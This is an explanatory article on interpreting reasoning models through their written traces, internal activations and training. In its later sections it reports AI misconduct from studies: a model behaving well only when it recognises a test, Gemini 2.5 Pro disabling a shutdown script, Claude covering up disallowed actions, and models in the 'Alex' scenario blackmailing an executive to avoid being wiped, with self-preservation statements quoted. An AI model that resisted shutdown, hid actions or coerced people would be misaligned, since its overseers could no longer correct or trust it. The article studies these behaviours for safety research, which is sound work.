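# Explaining how reasoning models reach their answers: written reasoning, internal activations and training data

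## How a reasoning model produces an answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it gives an answer. Given a competition mathematics problem, it may write several thousand words of working, including false starts, and then give a single number as its answer. Researchers call the written working a trace, or chain of thought. The trace may not be a true explanation of the answer, even if it looks like one. Anyone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer can examine the trace, the numbers the model computes while producing it, and the model's training data. With all three, researchers struggle to find evidence that an explanation is true and not merely plausible.

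### From text to the next token

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Both gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them.

The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, 2,880 of them in gpt-oss-120b. The list then passes through a stack of layers (36 in this model), and each layer adds something to it. The list as it stands at one layer, for one token, is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer roughly as follows, where h is the activation coming in:

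h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both parts of the layer add their output to the existing activation. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting list and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads (64 in gpt-oss-120b). A head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to one, and the head copies information from those positions to the current token in proportion to them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's list of numbers separately, and researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to it.

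After the last layer, the network converts the activation of the final token into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.6 they have about 0.80 and 0.20. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always draws the most probable token.

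Written reasoning can help because of this loop. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the network can carry out without writing them down. Each token in the trace brings another full pass, and earlier results stay in the text, where attention heads can retrieve them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, describes the text as a kind of external memory and gives the example of a head that attends to an earlier "Step 4" while the model is producing "Step 5".

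The text so far determines the probabilities of the next token, because anything else the network carries over from one pass to the next can be recomputed from that text. A researcher can therefore cut a trace at any point and have the model continue from there a hundred times. Each continuation that runs to the final answer is called a rollout.

### One question, two answers

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) prints most of a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. The tempting answer is 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front does not count.

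The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers and 1,920 attention heads, and it ran at temperature 0.6. In the first dozen sentences of the trace, it applies the four-bit rule to the number of digits and gets 20 bits. Sentence 12 raises the possibility of a leading zero, and sentence 13 proposes working out the number in decimal instead. Over the next twenty sentences, the model calculates a value of 419,430, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288) and so needs 19 bits. The model identifies the conflict with 20, repeats the whole decimal calculation with the same result, and at sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros are the cause. Every rollout the researchers sampled from about sentence 74 onward ended in the right answer.

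Another run of the same model on the same question can end with the answer 20. Sentence 13 is one point where runs diverge. Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model produced there when they sampled again. Two of them, which began converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step, led to a correct answer, and the other three led to a wrong one. Oddly, one of those three begins by stating the fact that settles the question, that the first digit is 0110 in binary. The network was the same in all these runs. The random draw picked a different token, which became part of the input, so the model generated everything after it from a different text.

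The answers to most questions would vary less between runs. The researchers chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that there would be variation to explain. When a model nearly always gets a question right, the wording of the trace still varies from run to run, but the answer hardly does.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Because answers vary, experiments on reasoning models usually compare distributions of answers, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how badly one set of probabilities, Q, describes outcomes that really follow another set, P. For each outcome, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, and then average these logarithms, weighting each by P's probability:

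D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose that without a certain sentence in the trace the model answers "19" with probability 0.3 and "20" with probability 0.7, and that with the sentence in place the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ −0.29 + 0.88 ≈ 0.58 nats.

A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping P and Q in this example gives about 0.53. It also doesn't measure correctness. A sentence that moves the model from 80% correct to 30% correct can score as highly as one that does the reverse, so a large value shows only that the answers changed.

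### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue text fluently but has not yet been trained to reason at length before answering. Developers then train it to do this using one of two methods, or both.

One route is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually full account of it. For a model called R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 outputs for each question. An output with the right final answer earned a reward of 1 and any other earned 0, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the proper markers. Training then compared each output with the rest of its group:

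advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct outputs more likely and those in wrong ones less likely. It also includes an estimate of KL divergence, which penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

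Two features of this recipe matter when interpreting the traces. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't favour traces that accurately report how the network reached that answer. The recipe also applies a single advantage to the whole output, so training reinforces a sentence that contributed nothing to a correct answer as strongly as the one that solved the problem.

The other route is imitation, also called distillation. A stronger model writes traces, developers filter them, and a second model learns to predict the filtered traces token by token, as in pretraining. DeepSeek-AI released several smaller models distilled from R1, including the model in the bits example.

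R1's own training combined both. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI began R1's training with a few thousand traces that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered performance. Later it trained R1 on about 800,000 further examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces with correct answers. As a result of this training, R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek-AI attributes the vivid style to its own engineering and warns that it may lead people to trust the model more than they should. The warning seems right, since traces read like a person thinking aloud partly because somebody chose training examples that read that way.

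### Spending more tokens on a question

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. The simplest way to increase it in a reasoning model is to let the trace run longer. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to respond to a keyword in the prompt that sets the effort to low, medium or high. Without access to tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3%, 80.4% and 95.8% on AIME 2024 at the three levels. On MMLU, a broad exam that relies heavily on knowledge, going from low to high raised its score only from 85.9% to 90.0%. More effort can also lower scores. On a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

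Difficulty seems to explain much of this pattern. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that ask for the most likely explanation of something. On the third of the problems that people found hardest, the model got 69.2% right at high effort and 53.8% at low effort. High effort had no such advantage on the easiest third.

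The length of a single trace is weak evidence of whether its reasoning helped. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, includes both gpt-oss models at several effort levels. Higher effort gave better results overall, but both models used more tokens on the questions they got wrong, probably because hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers.

A developer can also use tokens on several separate attempts and take the most common answer. This raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%.

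### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from a model's activations. Bogdan and colleagues trained one to classify the sentences in a trace by function (planning, calculating, checking and so on) from the activations in the last layer. It scored an average of 0.71 out of 1 across eight categories on traces that were not in its training data.

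A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a prompt that assigned one word to a label and another word to a second label, with filler after each, and then asked for the first word. Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word. Yet a probe trained on the final layer in exactly those failures recovered the right word 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler, against about 2% by chance. This is enough to show that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read. But the tasks were artificial, and the models were small and wrote no long traces, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

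Analysing a probe in more detail does not establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) analysed a probe that separates true statements from false ones, looking for the components that drove the model's behaviour. The components that aligned best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove it. The researchers had to remove components and observe what changed to identify those that did.

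One way to intervene on a model is to add a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often obtain it by averaging activations from examples with some behaviour and subtracting the average from examples without it. Adding the vector while the model runs makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes it less likely. When this works, it shows that the direction can influence the behaviour. It doesn't show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out with the example of refusing a request. A strong intervention also doesn't prove that the model relies on that direction when it runs without steering.

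Both methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features, and its training penalises using many at once. People or other models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. This can reveal things nobody thought to test for, but the reconstruction is approximate and the labels are guesses. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including duplicate features and dictionaries that change with the random starting point. A labelled feature is best treated as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with an intervention.

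Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher prepares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a clean prompt that leads to the right answer and a corrupted one that does not, and runs the model on both. The researcher then reruns the corrupted prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and token with its counterpart from the clean run. If the model now gives the right answer, that location carries information that helps explain why the original answers differed. Karim and colleagues used about 160 such pairs to trace their models' failures to components late in the network.

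Unlike probing, patching gives causal evidence, but only about the contrast the researcher built into the prompts. A null result is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change. Long traces are difficult to explain because, as Barez and colleagues note, most current methods for mapping a network's internal computation explain how it produced one particular token. The average response in experiments by Bogdan and colleagues was 4,208 tokens long.

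## What would count as an explanation of an answer

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may want to know which parts of the written reasoning led to it, what computation inside the network produced it, or what training made the model likely to behave that way. These questions require different evidence, and their correct answers can have little in common.

### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose a reasoning model works out 17 × 24 and writes 398. It then writes "Wait", multiplies again, gets 408 and gives that as its answer.

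One explanation, based on the trace, is that the model answered 408 because it wrote "Wait" and repeated the multiplication. A researcher could check this by sampling many rollouts from just before that word. If the rollouts without a second attempt usually ended in 398, the second attempt changed the answer.

An explanation in terms of the network would describe how the activations at the end of the first attempt made "Wait" more likely than a statement of the result, and how later activations produced the digits of 408. It would include the layers, directions or features involved, and it should apply to other questions.

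In terms of training, pretraining may have given the model the ability to redo a calculation, while reasoning training taught it when to do so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes some evidence for this from a project in which Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of the reasoning model's traces. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the base model continued from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking. The researchers then had the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to choose when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's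 performance. This supports the idea that reasoning training largely teaches timing, but it doesn't identify the examples that taught it.

These explanations also lead to different predictions. Deleting the sentence that begins with "Wait" should change the answer in this run. Suppressing an activation direction that promotes backtracking should change many runs, and changing the training data should change the next model trained on it. A correct explanation of 408 based on the trace gives no reason to expect the model to recheck its next multiplication.

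### What right and wrong answers show

We can't answer any of these questions from test scores, though people often treat the scores as evidence of whether a model understands a problem. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple did so in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models puzzles that they made larger step by step, for example by adding disks or blocks, and compared reasoning models with standard ones, including DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail later than standard ones but have the same fundamental limitations.

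*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes the conclusion. It argues that the scoring did not distinguish between an inability to reason and a limit on how much a model can write out. It also argues that researchers should check that a puzzle has a solution before marking a model down for failing it, and that solution length is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

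The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the point about length. Moving n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, but the procedure is the same at every size. A solver that followed the procedure but made random errors on one move in 10,000 would finish the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle about 4% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when a solver has the right method, though this doesn't show that the models had it.

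Later results made the pessimism about models' ability outdated. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt. These successes don't show how the models produce their answers, because mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the network that found it.

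A correct answer reveals little about the method that produced it, even in simple arithmetic. A network that had memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would score as well on them as one that added digit by digit and carried. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To add 36 and 59, the model used some features that calculate and others that act like a lookup table, covering sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, however, it described the school method of carrying digits.

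### How much of the network to explain

This kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a network. Its most ambitious aim is to explain all of them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the Anthropic team's long-term agenda as breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how the components interact to produce behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the aim, which compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. For the multiplication above, full success would mean accounting for every component that affected the choice of "Wait" and the digits of 408.

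Google DeepMind's team turned away from this aim during 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues now choose problems that they think matter for the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a problem the team expects in future ones. They say they changed mainly because models now show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they are in a test, and because progress on reverse-engineering has been disappointing. The obstacles they list include the errors of sparse autoencoders, the way networks compensate for interventions, and the growing dependence of answers on sampled text.

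Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. They now think judging them this way was a mistake, because nobody could tell how much a somewhat lower error mattered. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

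Nanda and colleagues' main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues count it in the approach's favour that the team did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, but they add that it is hard to rule out that such a change is a side effect of the intervention.

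Some of this work doesn't look inside the network. In one of Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of mathematics problems after being warned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. After reading the traces, the researchers guessed that the model could not follow both of its instructions. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. This is good evidence for their explanation because it correctly predicted which change would stop the behaviour. We still don't know how the network weighs conflicting instructions or why training left it inclined to finish the task.

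A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies that describe model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a problem for the pragmatic methods that take the least effort, such as reading the trace, which worked in the shutdown case because the conflict between the instructions appeared there.

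Without fully understanding a model, developers can't make certain guarantees about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can currently discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) only by trial. If they could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic path to understanding models well enough for the robust guarantees that some people want. Proxy tasks can't replace such guarantees, because a method may succeed on the proxy task and fail elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and misses real strategic deception.

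Critics worry about how the new standard will affect the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than the methods they now have to beat, which never look inside the model. It concludes that the work that survives will be whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories, and another replies that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Nanda and colleagues don't want reverse-engineering to stop, but they regard it as one bet among several and want its supporters to show results on tasks.

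Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in a 2026 post that neural networks are less tangled than researchers have thought. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes his example, a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron had seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata found that it detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of layer raised a language model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That is encouraging, but the figure is an average, and the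 rare behaviour that worries safety researchers could depend on the activations that were removed.

### Whether the trace is an explanation

Many researchers treat the written trace itself as the explanation, which Barez, Wu and colleagues argue is a mistake. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), they examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them, including 16 of the 42 on medicine, presented the trace as a way to interpret the model.

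Barez and colleagues set three conditions for an explanation, and they call a trace faithful if it meets all of them. The steps must be sound by the standards of logic or the relevant field. They must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. The explanation must also be complete, meaning that it includes all the relevant causes. Soundness seems out of place here. If the model had stopped at 398 because of a slip that it wrote out in full, the trace would be unsound but would still explain the answer very well. A narrower definition of faithfulness, as the degree to which a trace reports the factors that caused the answer, avoids this problem.

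The next premise is that networks compute in parallel. To solve 24 ÷ 3, for example, a network may recall a memorised fact and calculate the division at the same time. A trace is a single sequence of sentences, so it can describe at most one of these routes and must be incomplete. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. A larger problem is that every explanation leaves something out, and they accept that an incomplete trace can still be informative. One common test checks whether a trace mentions a hint planted in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed it passed other tests of faithfulness. So the argument needs evidence that traces omit causes that matter, as well as evidence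 of parallel computation.

Barez and colleagues also treat redundancy as evidence that a model was not relying on a step in its written working. If a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the working for √144, the model still answers 12. But the model may have used that step originally, because a network that can reach 12 in two ways will still reach it without one of them. The model can also simply recall this square root, so the example is weak evidence about problems that take thousands of tokens.

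A trace that contradicts its own answer is harder to explain away. In one example, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 calculates the third side as 16. It then adds 13, the correct length, without mentioning the change. Using 16 would have given a perimeter of 33 instead of 30, so the 13 must have come from some computation that isn't in the trace.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They note that training rewards only the answer, and they survey studies that formally checked whether traces lead logically to their solutions and found that the traces fell short. They also object to DeepSeek-AI interpreting the word "aha" in a trace as a moment of insight. They argue that a person who says "aha" has had a change of internal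 state, whereas the model's next pass differs from the previous one only by one extra token.

The word "aha" is weak evidence of insight. But a single token can matter a great deal, as it did when Venhoff and Arcuschin's base model continued from "Wait", and something in the activations made that token likely.

Kambhampati and colleagues usefully distinguish traces, which a model writes before answering, from explanations it gives afterwards. Barez and colleagues use Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying digits as evidence against traces, but the model gave that explanation after answering, so it shows little about them.

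The difference matters because the model reads its trace as it generates it, which makes the text part of the computation, much as figures on paper are part of a person's long multiplication. Both groups of critics accept that this is possible. Barez and colleagues call a trace causal when changing or removing its steps would change the answer, but they argue that a causal trace can still omit other causes. Kambhampati and colleagues criticize only claims about what human readers can learn from traces, not research on how the tokens help the model.

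The reply shows that a trace can cause an answer, but not that the trace's sentences work as a reader would assume. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. They also cite experiments in which models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues from such results that traces improve performance without having a meaning users can rely on.

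A trace can also be useful when it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasoning in a trace even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. The reasoning may justify the diagnosis, but it would not reveal a bias in those cases.

To test whether a model uses a step as written, a researcher can change the step's meaning and see whether the answer changes to match. If the researcher changed the result of the second multiplication from 408 to 418, a model that relied on the written result would answer 418. Barez and colleagues recommend this general approach, but they warn that a rewritten step may be unlike anything in the model's training, so the answer might change because the text is strange rather than because the step was important.

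## Which written steps change the answer

A researcher can test whether a step mattered without rewriting it by hand. They cut the trace just before the step, let the model continue, and compare its answers with those it gives when the step is kept. The size of the difference is the step's causal importance. Deciding what should replace the step is difficult, and the choice affects which sentences turn out to matter. The model could answer with no further text, generate the step afresh, or write something with a different meaning.

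### Three measures of importance

In forced answering, the researcher interrupts the trace after a sentence and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this 100 times gives a distribution of answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions just before and just after it. The method needs little compute because each sample takes only a few tokens, but it measures only what the model can answer immediately. A sentence that starts a long calculation may score zero, because the model has to answer before it can do the calculation.

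Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. The researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence S and samples 100 rollouts, in each of which the model writes some replacement T and carries on. The researcher also samples 100 rollouts with S kept in place. If A′ is the answer without S and A is the answer with it, then

resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) )

where D is the KL divergence. Often, though, the replacement just repeats S in other words, and a rollout like that reveals nothing about what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues therefore defined counterfactual importance, which uses only the rollouts whose replacement has a different meaning (T ≉ S):

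counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

They compared meanings with a small network that converts a sentence into a list of 384 numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. They counted a replacement as different in meaning if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data.

In the earlier example of KL divergence, a sentence raised the probability of the answer "19" from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose that 80 of the 100 replacements merely restate that sentence. Across all 100 rollouts, the model then answers "19" about 70% of the time, and the resampling importance is only 0.03 nats. The counterfactual importance is still 0.58 nats, but it is estimated from only the 20 rollouts whose replacements differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than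 about ten such rollouts. If the true rate of an answer is 50%, that answer will appear in three or fewer of ten rollouts about one time in six.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems whose answers varied between runs. For each chosen problem, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong one. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and they sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14%. They left out everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

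Which kinds of sentence mattered most depended on the measure. Calculations shifted the answers most under forced answering, but plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations and recalled facts on counterfactual importance. The counterfactual result also held for a second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same questions.

Forced answering can miss a sentence that changes the answer, as it does in the trace about how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first arrives at 20 bits, and between sentences 6 and 12 its rollouts become less and less likely to end in the correct answer, 19. Accuracy jumps when sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, and this sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. But when the researchers made the model answer at that point, its accuracy was zero, since the only result it had written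 down was 20. Forced answering therefore assigns the importance to later sentences, such as the one that calculates 19.

Once the model has proposed the conversion, it nearly always goes on to do the same arithmetic, such as multiplying 6 by 65,536. Counterfactual importance identifies the points where a run could have gone another way. It doesn't measure how much the answer depends on a sentence, so a step that the model needs and always takes, like this arithmetic, may get a low score, or no reliable score because so few replacements differ from it.

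The similarity filter may also exaggerate the gap between plans and calculations. "The number is 19 bits" and "The number is 20 bits" share nearly all their words, so a network that compares general meaning would probably rate them as very similar. The filter would then discard the rollouts in which a calculation came out differently, which are the ones that would show that the calculation mattered. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations produced fewer dissimilar replacements than plans. Some of this difference must be real, because a sum has only one right result, but the filter could account for the rest. Comparing the numbers in each pair of sentences, as well as their overall meaning, would help show how much the filter contributes.

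### How one sentence affects later ones

Resampling can also measure how much one sentence affects a later one. The score is the probability that the later sentence, or one very like it, appears when the earlier sentence is present, minus the probability when a different sentence replaces the earlier one.

Expressions of doubt can have a large effect on a trace without improving the answer. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model is asked how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets a difference of 89 instead of 90. Writing this result raises the probability of the next sentence, which remarks that the difference seems large, by 0.24. That remark raises the probability of going through each step again by 0.32. Near the end, a proposal to recheck the fours in the hundreds place raises the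 probability of the sentence that states the final answer by 0.41. The model doesn't find the missing 4 in any of this checking.

To look for signs of importance inside the network, the researchers also measured how much attention each sentence received, in each attention head, from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few earlier sentences. The heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. Receiver heads also tended to focus on the same sentences as one another. Plans, doubts and checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received very little.

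The researchers disabled attention heads because attention alone doesn't show that a sentence has an effect. Disabling the 512 strongest receivers among the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy on a set of 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the drop came from losing so many heads of any kind. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% for the receiver heads and 53% for the others, and with 128 disabled, neither figure differed measurably from normal. The evidence that reasoning training creates or strengthens receiver heads is also mixed. In the 14B model, the sentences that drew the most attention received 1.8 times as much as they did in its base model, but the researchers found no such difference for the Llama model.

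A third method, attention suppression, blocks every head from attending to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change at each later token. In the trace about 66666, it links sentence 12, a proposal to check the answer of 20, to sentence 43, which contains the conflicting result of 19. It also links sentence 43 to sentence 65, a question about why the two differ, and sentence 12 directly to sentence 66, which offers leading zeros as a possible reason. These links match how a reader would describe the argument, as a proposal, a conflict and a resolution. However, the model was never trained with sentences blocked, so some of the measured change may just be a reaction to unfamiliar conditions.

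These methods agree with resampling only modestly. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver-head scores and 0.20 for attention suppression. The figure for suppression rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that rollouts are noisy and the methods measure partly different things. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so researchers who used different methods to find the most important sentences in a trace would often choose different ones.

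### Ideas that return after removal

A model may leave out an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later. Replacing the original sentence then seems to have no effect, even if the idea is essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by removing an idea repeatedly. They resampled from the sentence and searched the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there, and so on until the idea no longer appeared. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They also defined a stricter version of counterfactual importance, called counterfactual++, which uses only the rollouts in which nothing similar to the sentence appears from that point on:

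importance++ = D( p(A′ | no later sentence ≈ S) ‖ p(A) )

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model then sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

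Statements of self-preservation in the traces, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little measured effect on the blackmail, though they seem to explain it. They were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which for a choice between two outcomes corresponds to moving a 50% rate by roughly two to four percentage points. Plans scored higher, including the model's first proposals to email Kyle about the affair. Ordinary counterfactual importance differed little between these categories, so the finding depends on the stricter counterfactual++ measure.

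Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are rationalizations and not causes of the decision. The model would probably have made the blackmail threat without them, so the result is good evidence against quoting one as the reason for the threat. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model has a motive to preserve itself, and the researchers call it a null finding that does not settle that question.

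One problem is that every rollout starts from the same prompt, which includes the emails about the 5 p.m. wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. If reading this prompt makes a model inclined to avoid being shut down, that inclination could affect its decision even if it never writes about survival.

The categories also separate statements that may express the same motive. The researchers classify a threat to expose Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe" as a plan, though it also gives the purpose of the blackmail. They classify a statement that the board will decommission the model in less than seven minutes as urgency. Removal can miss statements of the same motive too, because it covers only sentences that resemble the original. "My primary goal is survival" and "Must prevent wipe at all costs" are both examples of self-preservation,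 but their wording is so different that a rollout might drop one and keep the other. Removal also leaves earlier statements in the trace unchanged.

The researchers also inserted statements of self-preservation, and this had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, so it is less likely that the measure missed their influence. Changing the prompt would test the motive more directly. For example, researchers could keep the affair but remove the threat to the model, then see how often it still resorts to blackmail.

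### Edits that the model would not have written

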